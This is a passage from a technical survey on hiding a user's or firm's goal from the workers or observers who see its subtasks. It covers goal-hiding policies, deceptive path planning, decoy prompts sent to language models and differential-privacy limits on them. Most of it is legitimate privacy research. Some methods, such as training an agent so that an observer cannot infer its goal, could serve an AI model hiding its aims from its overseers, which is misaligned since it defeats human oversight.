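3. Make actions more likely if they led to a higher total than expected. This is REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm.
4. Adjust the policy directly to reduce the divergence in the current state, or to increase it if β is positive.

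Because the total in step 3 includes later penalties, Alice also learns to move towards states where different goals call for the same action. Training doesn't require Bob or a model of how Bob thinks. Strouse and colleagues also tested a version for observers who can see Alice's position but not her actions. It penalises the mutual information between state and goal, and requires counting how often Alice visits each state.

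In the first experiment, Alice moved around a five-by-five grid with a possible goal in each top corner. Reaching the right corner earned 1 point and reaching the wrong one lost 1 point. When trained to hide the goal, Alice went straight up for as long as she could before turning, which did not lengthen the path. The researchers then froze Alice's policy and trained Bob to reach the same goal by watching her. Bob took about 30% longer than he did with an Alice trained to reveal the goal. With an Alice trained only for reward, Bob's time fell in between, but closer to his time with the Alice that revealed the goal.

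In the second experiment, Alice had to take a longer route to hide her goal. She needed a key to open one of two doors, and could pick up either the key for that door or a master key that was farther out of her way. Without a penalty on information, she always took the shortest route, and Bob reached the door before her or at the same time in nearly every episode. With the penalty, she learned to take the master key about half the time, and Bob arrived before her or at the same time in far fewer than half of the episodes.

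For a decomposer, the state would be the questions and answers so far, the action would be the next subtask, and the reward would be the quality of the final result. The master key corresponds to a shared decomposition, which takes more work but delays the point where the goals require different actions. The delay is useful if the secret expires, as when a planned takeover stops being secret once the firm announces its bid. It doesn't improve a bound on what the whole stream of subtasks reveals, because that bound counts the last subtask as much as the first.

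The penalty can still limit what the whole stream reveals about the goal. By the chain rule for mutual information, the divergences summed over an episode are, on average, at least as large as the information the whole episode carries about the goal, provided that the policy depends on the past only through the current state and that neither the starting state nor the environment's responses depend on the goal. Like any limit on mutual information, this one applies only to the average leak. The experiments also discounted later steps, so the penalty Alice trained on was smaller than this sum.

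*Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (Cundy and Ermon, 2020) applied a similar penalty to any private fact that influences a program's actions. In one test, an assistant had ten steps to connect its owner to websites through one of four servers. Which server was fastest depended on the owner's internet address, which was the secret. The assistant could also use a step to buy a virtual private network (VPN), which made all four servers almost as fast.

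When trained for reward alone, the assistant always used the fastest server, and each choice revealed 1.38 nats, almost all of the address. When trained with the penalty, it bought the VPN first and then used the same server regardless of the address, which reduced the leakage to 0.0047 nats. The takeover firm could similarly pay for a database that covers all 100 companies and search it privately.

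Cundy and Ermon compared this with a differentially private learning algorithm, which revealed 0.11 nats at its noisiest setting and earned less reward. But that algorithm protects the rewards used in training, not the owner's address. Buying the VPN for every address and then using one server satisfies differential privacy for the address with ε = 0, so the comparison isn't evidence against using an ε bound to protect the goal.

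Cundy and Ermon's main penalty also assumes an adversary who sees a single action, so it would not penalize the reused coin described earlier, which leaks only across questions. They also give a version that covers the whole sequence of actions. In a further test, the training procedure assumed that the secret followed a bell curve. Leakage measured under that assumption fell to zero, but a more flexible estimate showed it rising again in later steps. A catalogue avoids this problem because its bound doesn't depend on an estimate.

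### Goal obfuscation in planning

Researchers in automated planning study a similar problem called *goal obfuscation*, in which a robot has to reach a goal while an observer who knows the possible goals watches it. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) calls a plan private if the observations fit several goals, and a planning algorithm secure if it produces the same observations whichever of those goals it is given. Security in this sense corresponds to ε = 0 among those goals.

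Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati use the weaker standard in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018). They call a plan *k-ambiguous* if it achieves the true goal and the observations are consistent with at least k candidate goals. Their algorithm tracks every state the observer considers possible and searches for a plan that ends with k goals among those states. In their main example, a robot arm rearranges blocks, and the observer can tell that the arm has lifted a block but not which one.

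Hiding the goal made the plans longer. In one block problem, the shortest plan took 6 actions and the 3-ambiguous plan took 12, including picking up a block and putting it straight back down. Across three sets of test problems, plans that fitted five goals averaged 6.9 to 9.3 observations, compared with 5.3 to 6.9 for plans designed to reveal the goal.

A k-ambiguous plan leaves k goals possible, but it may give little protection because one goal may be far more likely than the others. An observer who has the planning program can also run it once for each candidate goal and see which run reproduces the observations. This attack can identify the goal if the program has no randomness, because it then decomposes a given goal the same way every time. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest adding random noise to the search, but they don't prove how much protection the noise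 gives.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning, describes a randomized version with a proof. The robot picks k goals at random, including the true one, then picks one of the k at random as a stand-in for the true goal. It runs the planner for the stand-in, then looks for a plan that reaches the true goal while producing the same observations. If the goals are independent, even an observer with unlimited computing power can identify the true goal with probability at most 1/k.

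The limit of 1/k applies to only one run. Drawing a new set for each run would expose the true goal, as with the fresh decoys described earlier, so the robot should store the set and reuse it. By the likelihood-ratio measure, the scheme still has an infinite ε unless the set includes every candidate goal, because the observations can rule out goals outside the set.

These results also depend on the observer being unable to tell some of the robot's actions apart, whereas a worker reads every word of a subtask. The closest the firm can come to a hidden action is to conceal how it uses the answers. For example, it can ask for the energy costs of every brewer on its list and use the figures for only one.

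Some observers ought to know the goal. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, plan for a friend and an adversary who watch the same actions with different sensors. In their example, two factories each hold two packages, and a truck has to deliver two of the four. Only the friend can tell which factory a package came from. If the truck takes both packages from one factory, the friend knows which two it is delivering, while the adversary still considers all six pairs possible. Similarly, a decomposer could share the catalogue and the true goal with a trusted auditor, while the worker sees only the look-ups.

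Observers can also learn from experience. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent made 400 trips across a map with five possible destinations. The observer, a neural network, guessed the destination after seeing about half of each path, and learned the right answer afterwards. Earlier deception methods worked at first, but became steadily less effective as the observer learned their patterns. A new method, which also adjusts the agent's starting strategy every two trips to anticipate the observer's learning, kept the destination better hidden but made the paths slightly longer. In a related test, pirates chased the agent to the destination the observer rated most likely, and the capture rate rose over time for every method, including the new one.

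The new method requires the observer's guess after each trip, which a decomposer normally can't see. A catalogue with a known ε doesn't need this feedback, because its bound holds even if the worker knows all the probabilities.

*Quantifying Trade-offs between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (Wang, Guralnik and Dixon, 2026) examines a more basic conflict, between keeping a vehicle stable and hiding its goal. Engineers usually design a vehicle's controller to be stable, meaning that it steers back towards the goal after any disturbance. Every correction points towards the goal, so an observer becomes more certain of the goal as the vehicle approaches it.

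The observer keeps 2,000 guesses about the vehicle's destination and arrival time, and raises the weight of those that predict its movements well. To hide both, the vehicle heads for a point near the middle of the positions the guesses predict. No guess then gains much over the others, which keeps the likelihood ratios close to 1. A number μ between 0 and 1 sets how far the vehicle moves towards that point instead of following its planned route, and a limit on how far it may stray from the route also limits μ.

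Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the privacy loss at each update stays within a set limit with probability at least 1 − δ. If every update meets its condition, the limit holds across H updates with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. Their simulated trip lasted 75 seconds with ten updates a second, so a 95% guarantee for the whole trip would require δ below about 0.00007.

When the two requirements conflicted, one version of the controller put privacy first and the other put the route first. The privacy-first version spent 7.0% of the time below its privacy threshold and 5.5% outside the permitted corridor around the route. The route-first version never left the corridor and spent 8.2% of the time below the threshold, so leaving the corridor added little privacy. The guarantee also covers only this kind of observer, which the vehicle has to simulate to choose its movements.

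The takeover firm faces a similar conflict near the end of its job. Its early look-ups can be general, but its offer price depends on facts about one company. If no shared plan covers those facts, the firm may have to find them itself.

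## Mixing real subtasks with decoys

Instead of finding those facts itself, the firm can ask the researcher for the same facts about several companies and use only the answers about its target. The other look-ups are *decoys*, subtasks issued only to hide the real ones. The researcher still receives each real question unchanged, so the answer is as good as it would be without any protection. Decoys add work, and they protect the firm only as long as the researcher can't tell them from the real subtasks.

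### ConfusionPrompt

Mai and colleagues built ConfusionPrompt, the scheme they compared with noisy rewriting in the tests described earlier, for people who use an online language model. Three small models on the user's own computer prepare the questions and combine the answers:

1. A *decomposer* splits the question into sub-prompts, with as few private details in each as possible.
2. For each sub-prompt, a *generator* writes decoys by replacing the private details and keeping the rest of the sentence. A question about the responsibilities of software engineers might become one about school teachers.
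3. The program checks the decoys against three conditions and generates more until enough of them pass.
4. The user sends the real and decoy sub-prompts to the online model together.
5. The user keeps the answers to the real sub-prompts and discards the rest.
6. A *recomposer* turns those answers into an answer to the original question.

The conditions come from a formula for the risk of sending a batch of prompts. Let π(p) be how plausible the observer finds prompt p beforehand, and let p₀ be the real prompt. Then

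Risk = Σ_p [π(p) / Σ_p′ π(p′)] · Sim(p, p₀)

where both sums run over the batch. The fraction is the observer's belief that p is the real prompt, and Sim measures how much p resembles it. The risk falls if the decoys differ from the real prompt, if there are many of them, and if they are plausible.

Each condition has its own parameter. The similarity between a private detail and its replacement must be at most λ. The real value of a detail may appear in at most a fraction μ of the prompts, even among prompts that match everything else the observer already knows. A small language model must rate how genuine each decoy looks at ρ or higher, on a scale from 1 to 4.

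The limit μ can force the firm to send many decoys. Suppose the firm wants to know how a drought in Flanders would affect a brewery that exports to Poland. The question has three private details: the region, the industry and the export market. With μ = 1/15, a researcher who has learned two of them must still see 15 possible values for the third. The firm therefore needs every combination of 15 regions, 15 industries and 15 markets, or 15³ = 3,375 prompts, including the real one. In general, a question with U private details needs (1/μ)^U prompts in total.

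Splitting the question reduces this number. The firm can ask separately how much groundwater companies in Flanders may draw during a drought, how much water a brewery uses, and what rail freight to Poland costs. Each sub-prompt has one private detail and needs 15 versions, so 45 prompts are enough. In this ideal case the number is U/μ, which grows in proportion to U. If the split left two details together, the firm would need 15² + 15 = 240 prompts.

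With μ = 1/15, ConfusionPrompt scored an AUC of 0.73 to 0.74 on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 for the same online models without protection. On MuSiQue it got 45% to 54% of the answers exactly right, compared with 44% to 56%. The small losses presumably come from splitting the questions and recombining the answers, so more decoys shouldn't increase them. Generating the decoys took about 30 seconds per question at μ = 1/5 and 161 seconds at μ = 1/30.

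The user also pays for every decoy answer. Mai and colleagues suggest sending the common part of the question once, followed by a list of the details to fill in. This shortens the prompts, but the online model still answers every version.

### Sub-prompts that give each other away

ConfusionPrompt generates and counts the decoys for each sub-prompt separately, but the worker sees all the sub-prompts and can compare them. In the drought example, the researcher receives 15 regions, 15 industries and 15 export markets. The target is one of the few companies that match an entry in all three lists.

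Suppose each detail has 60 possible values, spread at random over the 100 candidate companies. Each list covers a quarter of the values, so a wrong company matches all three lists with probability 1/64. On average, about 1.5 of the 99 wrong companies match all three. A researcher who picks at random among the matching companies is right about 51% of the time, although one might expect a limit of 7% from μ = 1/15.

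Questions that build on one another are even easier to link. To find the capital of a town's county, someone first has to find the county and then ask for its capital. If the later question names the county, an observer can check which towns in the earlier batch lie in a county named in the later batch.

The firm can close this gap by drawing its decoys from the candidate goals and deriving the decoy subtasks from them. It picks 14 other companies from its list and sends the three look-ups that each of the 15 companies would need. The total is again 45 look-ups, or fewer where the companies' needs overlap. Every decoy company now matches all three lists, so a researcher who finds the 15 equally plausible can't be more than 7% sure of the target.

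### Can the worker spot the decoys?

The 7% limit fails if some companies are less plausible than others. If the researcher finds the target ten times as plausible as each of the 14 decoys, their belief in it rises to 10/(10 + 14), or 42%. The limit μ depends only on the number of prompts, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

ConfusionPrompt relies on its genuineness score to keep decoys plausible, but the score measures fluency. Any perfectly fluent sentence gets the top score of 4, including an implausible one such as "How much water does a violin use?" The similarity limit λ makes such decoys more likely because it requires the replacement for "brewery" to have little to do with breweries.

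Mai and colleagues trained BART-large, a model with about 400 million parameters, to pick the real prompt out of a batch. Its accuracy approached random guessing as they raised the required fluency from 1 to 4. They also ran the gender-guessing attack mentioned earlier on tweets hidden among decoys. With μ at 1/15 or below, the attack did about as well as it did against word replacement with ε at 1 or below. This similarity in one attacker's success rate doesn't give ConfusionPrompt the guarantee that comes with ε = 1.

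A model of that size contains little information about breweries. Mai and colleagues expect that more advanced attackers could do better, and they leave attacks using large language models with domain knowledge to future work. They describe their conditions as an improvement on sending unprotected prompts, not as a substitute for a formal guarantee.

Even simple classifiers can recognise careless decoys. *TrackMeNot* is a browser extension that hides a person's web searches among automatic ones. *Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025) mixed 390 TrackMeNot searches with real searches that AOL published in 2006, and four standard classifiers told them apart with 72% to 84% accuracy. Decoys can still help against an observer who sees less than the full text, such as only the browsing traces in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025), but a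 worker reads every subtask in full.

Using a better generator can also expose the real prompt. Mai and colleagues found that GPT-4o wrote more fluent decoys than their local model, and they suggest masking the private details and asking an online model to fill the gaps. If the company running that model also receives the finished batch, it can pick out the real prompt as the one it didn't suggest. The firm should generate decoys on its own computer or use a provider that the worker has no access to.

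### A cap on guessing without differential privacy

Suppose the firm has solved these problems. It picks four decoy companies at random from a list of 100 equally plausible ones and sends the look-ups for the decoys and the real target. The researcher has a 20% chance of guessing the target.

Like the robot's random set of k goals, this scheme has an infinite ε, because the researcher can rule out the 95 companies that are missing. A given wrong company is missing with probability 95/99, so for any finite ε, the definition holds only if δ is at least 95/99, or about 0.96.

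To get a finite ε, the firm would sometimes have to leave out the look-ups it needs. Suppose it includes the target among the five companies with probability q and otherwise sends look-ups for five wrong ones. Comparing the probability of a particular set of five under a company in the set and under one outside it gives

e^ε = 19q / (1 − q)

At ε = 3, q is 51%, so the firm gets useful answers in about half its jobs. Randomized response with one company at a time gives useful answers in 17% of jobs at the same ε. Five times as much work therefore makes a useful result three times as likely, and it lowers the researcher's chance of guessing right from 17% to 10%. Because about half the jobs are still useless to the firm, practical decoy schemes always include the real question and give up the differential privacy guarantee.

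### Fresh decoys cancel out

A 20% cap for one batch can stop holding after a second. Suppose the firm needs another batch about the same target and hides the target among four freshly drawn decoys. The researcher looks for companies that appear in both batches. The target always does, while each of the first four decoys reappears with probability 4/99. The expected number of wrong companies left therefore falls from 4 after one batch to 4 × 4/99, or about 0.16, after two.

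After r rounds with d fresh decoys each, the expected number is 99 · (d/99)^r:

| Rounds | 4 fresh decoys each time | 49 fresh decoys each time | The same 4 decoys each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 49 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 24 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 12 | 4 |
| 7 | almost 0 | 0.7 | 4 |

With four new decoys in each round, the researcher can identify the target with certainty after two rounds in 85% of jobs, and the average chance of a correct guess rises from 20% to 92%. Using 49 decoys makes the job 50 times as large but only delays identification. After seven rounds, fewer than one wrong company remains on average.

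The paired brewers and dairies described earlier have this weakness, and it can appear within a single job. If the firm draws new decoy companies for each of its ten look-ups, every look-up that points to particular companies counts as a round. The weakness matters only if the researcher knows that the rounds belong together, which is obvious when they come from one client.

### Keeping the same decoys

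The remedy is to choose the four decoy companies once, store them with the target's name, and send every look-up for the same five companies. Because all five appear in every round, the researcher's chance of guessing the target stays at 20%.

RAPPOR's *permanent randomized response*, the stored noisy answer, works the same way. Erlingsson and colleagues accept that someone who collects enough reports will learn the stored answer exactly. This doesn't expose the true value, because the reports contain no other information about it. Similarly, the researcher can learn which five companies are on the firm's stored list, but further rounds reveal nothing about which of them is the target.

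For this to work, the firm has to treat the decoys as real until the job is over, with the same rules for follow-up questions and for stopping. This makes the job up to five times as large, but some of the work can be shared between companies. For example, one look-up on Belgian electricity prices serves every Belgian company in the set.

The stored set works less well when the goal changes. Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin (2017), in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately*, point out that stored answers violate differential privacy because a collector can distinguish a person whose value keeps changing from one whose value stays the same, however small ε is. They consider the leak limited, because a new answer reveals that the value has changed but not what the old or new value is.

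The leak can be larger when a firm switches from a brewer to the brewer's closest rival, as in the earlier case. If the firm draws four new decoys for the rival, the researcher looks for a company in the old set whose closest rival is in the new one. If no two companies share a closest rival, each old decoy passes this test with probability 4/99. The expected number of false pairs is again 0.16, so the researcher will probably identify both targets.

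The firm could avoid this by replacing each of the five companies in the old set with its closest rival. Every old company then has a match in the new set, so the switch doesn't help the researcher tell which one was real. This requires the firm to know its rule for switching and apply it to the decoys too. If the firm already has a second choice when it starts, it can include that company in the original set and switch later without changing anything the researcher sees.

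Ding and colleagues' own data, the number of seconds people used each app, also changed often by small amounts. The software they built for Microsoft rounds each figure to one of a few widely spaced values before looking up the stored answer, so a small change usually doesn't affect the answer. The firm could similarly divide its 100 companies into 20 fixed groups of five and always send look-ups for the target's whole group. This would hide a switch from one target to another in the same group. Grouping close rivals would hide the most likely switches but would also reveal the target's industry.

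### One decoy for each request

*PromptPET* (Yang, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) uses decoys to stop a chatbot provider from building a profile of its users. If a prompt asks for a therapist, a program on the user's computer might add a request for a dentist and tell the chatbot to answer each separately. The program then deletes the answer about the dentist. In the paper's tests, it recovered the answer to the original request 97.6% of the time.

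They compared this with three other ways of treating sensitive details in 2,182 real prompts, using GPT-4.1 as both the chatbot and the profiler. The privacy score below is higher when the profile drawn from the altered prompt differs more from the one drawn from the original. The usefulness score measures how much of the original answer remains. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

| Treatment of every sensitive detail | Privacy | Usefulness |
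|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Delete it | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Replace it with a broader term | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Replace it with a false one | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Keep it and add a decoy | 0.77 | 0.76 |

PromptPET's full version uses a language model to choose a treatment for each detail, following rules that another model refined by trial and error. It chose the decoy for 85% of details and scored 0.78 for privacy and 0.75 for usefulness, so following the rules was barely better than using decoys every time. PromptPET added a median delay of 11.6 seconds per prompt.

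The privacy score suits an advertiser's profile, which becomes less accurate when it includes a false interest. It is less useful for measuring what a worker can learn if the worker knows that one of two requests is a decoy, because a guess then has a 50% chance of being right. The chance is higher if the real request always comes in the same position. PromptPET also draws its decoys at random for each prompt. If someone asks about a therapist twice, with a dentist as the decoy the first time and an optician the second, a worker who sees both prompts can tell that the therapist request is real. Yang and colleagues treat attacks that compare several prompts as out of scope.

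### Sharing decoys with other users

One person's real question can serve as another's decoy. *SharedRequest* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this to reduce the cost of decoys by placing an intermediary between the users and the model provider.

Each user splits a question into a general part, such as "What are the recommended restaurants in", and a private part, such as "Britain". The user encrypts the private part so that only the provider can read it, and sends the intermediary the general part and about ten alternatives to each private detail. The intermediary groups questions that have the same general part, adds plausible combinations of the alternatives as decoys, shuffles everything and sends it to the provider. The provider answers each distinct question once without knowing who asked it, and masks the answers so that the intermediary can return them but not read them.

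The answers were about as good as those to unprotected questions. GPT-4o scored 0.900 on business questions with the scheme and 0.899 without it. In batches of 5,000 questions, sharing decoys cut their cost by a factor of 2 to 5.6 compared with every user sending their own, and the saving was largest when many users asked similar things. In batches of 100, the factor was only 1.6 to 2.1. These savings assume that the provider charges once for identical questions, which commercial services may not do.

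SharedRequest also gives a proof of a differential-privacy-style bound, but the proof has a gap. For each combination, the intermediary draws a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 2/ε, rounds it down, and adds that many copies. The proof compares the resulting counts as if the random number could take any value, but that number is never negative, so the intermediary can't remove a question that a user asked.

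At ε = 1, the setting in the experiments, the intermediary has a 39% chance (1 − e^(−1/2)) of adding no copies of a given combination. If no user asked about that combination either, the batch won't contain it, and the provider can rule it out. No finite ε alone can therefore limit the effect of swapping one private detail for another, and the bound holds only with a δ of at least 0.39.

A one-sided bound does hold. Any given batch is at most e^(ε/2) times as likely when a user asks about hops as when that user's request is absent, a factor of 1.65 at ε = 1. Seeing hops in the batch is therefore weak evidence that anyone asked about them.

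In practice, SharedRequest protects a user in the same way as other decoy schemes. Suppose the takeover firm is the only user with a certain general question, and its private detail has 49 equally plausible alternatives. At ε = 1, about 30 of them appear in the batch. The number of copies gives no further hint, so the provider has about a 3% chance of guessing right. But the intermediary draws new numbers of copies for every batch, and each alternative has only a 61% chance of appearing in each one. If the firm repeats the question and the provider can tell that the client is the same, the provider can rule out any alternative that is missing from a batch. After eight batches, fewer than one of the 49 remains on average.

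Other users asking the same question would fill some of these gaps, so the scheme works best for common questions. Many people might ask about warehouse rents in some city, but few ask about permits to draw groundwater. The intermediary and the provider can also still read the general part of the question, so asking how to value a company before a takeover would reveal the kind of job even if the question hid the company's name.

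## What a guarantee costs in accuracy and extra subtasks

Practical decoy schemes always include the real question, so they are not differentially private. The alternative is to keep a finite ε and accept that some jobs fail. In the earlier example, a firm that sent look-ups for five companies at ε = 3 got the facts it needed in 51% of jobs. No other mechanism with the same ε can do better with five companies.

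### The limit on success

Suppose there are K candidate goals, and each needs its own subtasks, with no overlap. A stream *serves* a goal if it contains every subtask that the goal needs. If no stream serves more than k goals, an ε-private mechanism serves the true goal with an average probability of at most

k·e^ε / (k·e^ε + K − k)

The average gives every goal equal weight. The limit can't hold for each goal separately, because the firm could send the brewer's look-ups whatever its target was. That scheme has ε = 0 and always works when the brewer is the target, though it fails for every other company.

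No published theorem appears to state this limit for subtasks, but the proof is elementary. Take any stream s that serves exactly k goals. (A stream that serves fewer satisfies a tighter limit.) Let a be the average probability of s under the k goals it serves, and b its average probability under the K − k goals it doesn't serve. The definition of ε says that s is at most e^ε times as likely under any served goal as under any unserved one, so a ≤ e^ε·b. Now add up the probability of s under all K goals. The share that comes from the served goals is

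k·a / (k·a + (K − k)·b) ≤ k·e^ε / (k·e^ε + K − k)

This holds for every stream, so it also holds when summed over all streams. Each goal's probabilities add up to 1, so the total for the K goals is K. The part from served goals is K times the average success rate, and dividing by K gives the limit.

When k = 1, the formula is the same as the limit on the guess probability, because a stream that serves only one company also identifies that company.

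For the takeover firm, with 100 companies and ten look-ups for each, the highest possible success rates are:

| Companies covered | Look-ups | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 60% |
| 5 | 50 | 5% | 12.5% | 51% | 89% |
| 20 | 200 | 20% | 40% | 83% | 97% |
| 50 | 500 | 50% | 73% | 95% | 99.3% |
| 90 | 900 | 90% | 96% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

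The firm can't improve on these figures by varying the size of its batches. The formula rises more and more slowly as k grows, so a firm that sometimes covers two companies and sometimes eight does no better than the limit for its average batch size.

Splitting the privacy budget between two batches doesn't help either. With ε = 3 and 100 possible look-ups, a single batch of ten companies includes the target 69% of the time. If the firm instead sends two independent batches of five companies at ε = 1.5 each, at least one includes the target only 35% of the time.

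Overlap between companies reduces the number of look-ups needed, because k is the number of companies, not the number of look-ups. If five of the ten look-ups are the same for every company, 50 look-ups cover nine companies instead of five, and the limit at ε = 3 rises from 51% to 67%. Covering all 100 companies takes 505 look-ups instead of 1,000.

### Subset selection reaches the limit

A mechanism from survey research achieves these rates exactly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mutual Information Optimally Local Private Discrete Distribution Estimation*, call it the k-subset mechanism, and later papers call it *subset selection*. The firm would use it as follows:

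1. With probability k·e^ε/(k·e^ε + K − k), put the target in the batch and add k − 1 other companies at random.
2. Otherwise, fill the batch with k wrong companies chosen at random.
3. Send all the look-ups for the k companies, in an order that doesn't depend on the target.

The earlier calculation for batches of five works for any batch size k, including k = 1, which is randomized response. If q is the probability in step 1, a particular batch is q/(1 − q) × (K − k)/k times as likely when it contains the target as when it does not, and this ratio equals e^ε.

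In a survey, by contrast, a respondent wants to tell the collector as much as possible within the limit set by ε. Wang and colleagues prove that subset selection with the right k reveals the most bits on average when all values are equally likely. For 100 values at ε = 3, their formula gives k = 11, which reveals 1.45 bits, compared with 1.26 for a batch of five and 0.48 for randomized response.

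A decomposer is meant to limit what the worker learns, so it has no reason to choose k this way. In these figures, the larger batch of five gives the researcher a lower chance of guessing the target than randomized response does, but it reveals more bits on average because it includes the target more often.

Survey software would also choose a batch size that doesn't suit the firm. *Optimal Compression of Locally Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2021), which credits subset selection to Ye and Barg, sets k to K/(1 + e^ε), rounded up. For 100 companies at ε = 3, k is five. With that k, the success formula gives about one half for any ε, until ε is so large that the batch contains a single company. A survey collector can tolerate this because the errors average out over many respondents, but the firm would lose about half its jobs.

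Nam, Park and Lee (2026), in *Optimal Privacy-Utility Trade-Offs in LDP*, prove a more general result. If a statistical task treats all K values alike, one of the subset-selection mechanisms with k between 1 and K − 1 is optimal, so a designer with 100 values has to compare only 99 mechanisms. The theorem concerns how well a collector can make decisions from the randomized output, whereas the firm already knows its target and only needs the batch to include the right look-ups.

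### Certain success means covering every goal

If δ = 0, a firm that can't accept any failed jobs has to include look-ups for all 100 companies in every job. This holds for any finite ε, so raising ε from 1 to 20 doesn't reduce the number of look-ups. Suppose a stream without the dairy's look-ups could appear when the target is the brewer. The ε bound would then require that stream to have a positive probability when the target is the dairy, and the job would fail whenever it appeared.

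The closest published result is about fetching records from a database without revealing which one the user wants. In *What Storage Access Privacy is Achievable with Small Overhead?*, Patel, Persiano and Yeo (2019) prove that if a server holds n public records and returns whole records on request, a scheme that never fails must fetch at least (1 − δ)n of them on average, whatever ε is. If each company's ten look-ups count as one record, a δ of one in a million lowers the requirement from 100 companies to 99.9999, and the firm would need a δ of about 0.95 to lower it to five.

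A small δ helps just as little when the firm does accept failures. To see this, apply the definition to the streams that serve one goal but not another, and add up the inequalities over all ordered pairs of goals. The limit becomes

(k·e^ε + (K − 1)·δ) / (k·e^ε + K − k)

which is less than δ above the earlier one.

Patel and colleagues also give a lower bound for schemes that sometimes fail. For a success rate of 51% at ε = 3, it requires at least 2.5 companies on average, while the exact limit requires five. They focus more on how the cost grows with the size of the database, and find that the number of records a scheme fetches can stay fixed as the database grows only if ε grows in proportion to log n.

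The same growth appears in the takeover job. To succeed 90% of the time with batches of five companies, the firm needs ε = 5.1 if the list has 100 companies and ε = 9.8 if it has 10,000. A researcher who knows only the list has an 18% chance of guessing the target in either case, even though an ε of 9.8 sounds like no protection at all. The high ε matters when the researcher knows more. If a rumour has narrowed the 10,000 companies to two and only one of them is in the batch, the researcher can be almost certain that it is the target.

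Patel and colleagues warn that small changes to such schemes can destroy the guarantee. For example, one scheme always fetches the wanted record and adds each of the others with probability 1/n. It satisfies the definition only with δ of at least (n − 1)/n, even though its ε appears to be about log n. The request leaves out most records, and a record that is left out can't be the one the user wanted.

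### What a cap on guessing costs

A firm that only wants to limit the researcher's chance of guessing the target can always get its answers with far fewer extra subtasks. With four stored decoys the chance is 20%, and with nine it is 10%.

Any scheme that always includes the target in the batch needs at least ten companies to cap the researcher's chance of identifying it at 10%. The researcher can always pick one of the companies in the batch at random. If the batch includes the target with probability p and covers at most k companies, this guess is right with probability at least p/k, so p/k cannot exceed the cap.

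The two kinds of guarantee compare as follows for 100 equally plausible companies:

| Guarantee | Look-ups for certain success | Look-ups for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Guess probability at most 20% | 50 | 50 |
| Guess probability at most 10% | 100 | 90 |
| ε = 5 | 1,000 | 60 |
| ε = 3 | 1,000 | 310 |
| ε = 1 | 1,000 | 770 |

Accepting failure in one job out of ten barely changes the number of look-ups a cap requires, but it cuts the number required for ε = 5 by a factor of more than 16. At ε = 5 the uninformed researcher still has a 15% chance of guessing right, so the 60 look-ups give roughly the same protection as a cap between 10% and 20%. They also limit what a better-informed researcher can conclude.

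### Searching for a number without revealing it

The firm in these examples knows its secret from the start. Sometimes a firm asks questions to learn the secret, as with the firm that tests prices on its customers. Tsitsiklis and colleagues call this problem *private sequential learning*.

In this model, a learner tries to locate an unknown number between 0 and 1 within an interval of width α. For each query, the learner picks a test value and learns from the reply whether the unknown number is at least that large. An observer sees the queries but not the replies, and tries to locate the number within an interval of width δ, which here is a distance, not a failure probability. The learner wants the observer to succeed with probability at most 1/L.

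Suppose the takeover firm wants to know the lowest total price at which half of the target's shareholders would sell, which is between zero and €1 billion. It surveys the shareholders at one test price after another. A rival bidder owns a few shares, so it sees every test price but not the results. The firm wants to find the price to within about €1,000 (α = 2⁻²⁰) while giving the rival at most a 10% chance (L = 10) of placing it within a range of about €31 million (δ = 2⁻⁵).

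Without a rival, the firm would use *bisection*. It would ask about €500 million, then about the middle of whichever half contains the answer, and so on. This takes 20 queries, but the last test price is within €1,000 of the answer, so the rival only has to copy it.

At the other extreme, the firm could ask about every multiple of €1,000 in a fixed order. The rival would learn nothing, but the firm would need about a million surveys.

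*Replicated bisection* combines these two strategies. The firm divides the range into ten equal parts and uses nine queries to find the part that contains the answer. It then bisects that part and repeats each query at the same relative position in the other nine parts. The rival sees ten identical searches and has a 10% chance of picking the real one. The whole search takes 179 queries.

Xu, Xu and Yang (2020), in *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping*, found a cheaper method. Early queries reveal only roughly where the answer is, which doesn't help a rival who needs to be within €31 million. Their strategy has three stages:

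1. Bisect openly until the remaining range is about L·δ wide.
2. Divide that range into L parts, each about δ wide, and find the part that contains the answer.
3. Bisect that part down to width α, copying every query in the other L − 1 parts.

This takes 170 queries in the example. The saving is larger when the rival needs more precision. If the rival had to be within €31,000, the new strategy would take 80 queries, while replicated bisection would still take 179.

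The smallest possible number of queries, when every value of the unknown number is equally likely, is approximately

log₂(1/(L·δ)) + L·log₂(δ/α)

Each logarithm is a number of halvings. The first term is the number of queries in the open search, and the second is the total for L runs of the detailed search. In the example, the formula gives about 152 queries, and Xu and colleagues prove that the true minimum is between 130 and 170.

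### Why another version of the problem needs only 35 queries

Tsitsiklis and colleagues mainly study a *deterministic* version, in which the unknown number is fixed and nobody assigns probabilities to its possible values. Xu and colleagues call the version with equally likely values the *Bayesian* one. In the deterministic version, the minimum is approximately

2L + log₂(max(2^(−L), δ)/α)

The example uses 35 queries, with a proven range of 31 to 35. Bisection alone needs 20, so privacy adds 15, compared with about 132 in the Bayesian version.

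The reason is a weaker definition of privacy. In the deterministic version, the queries have to leave enough possible values, however unlikely, that the observer would need at least L intervals of width δ to cover them all.

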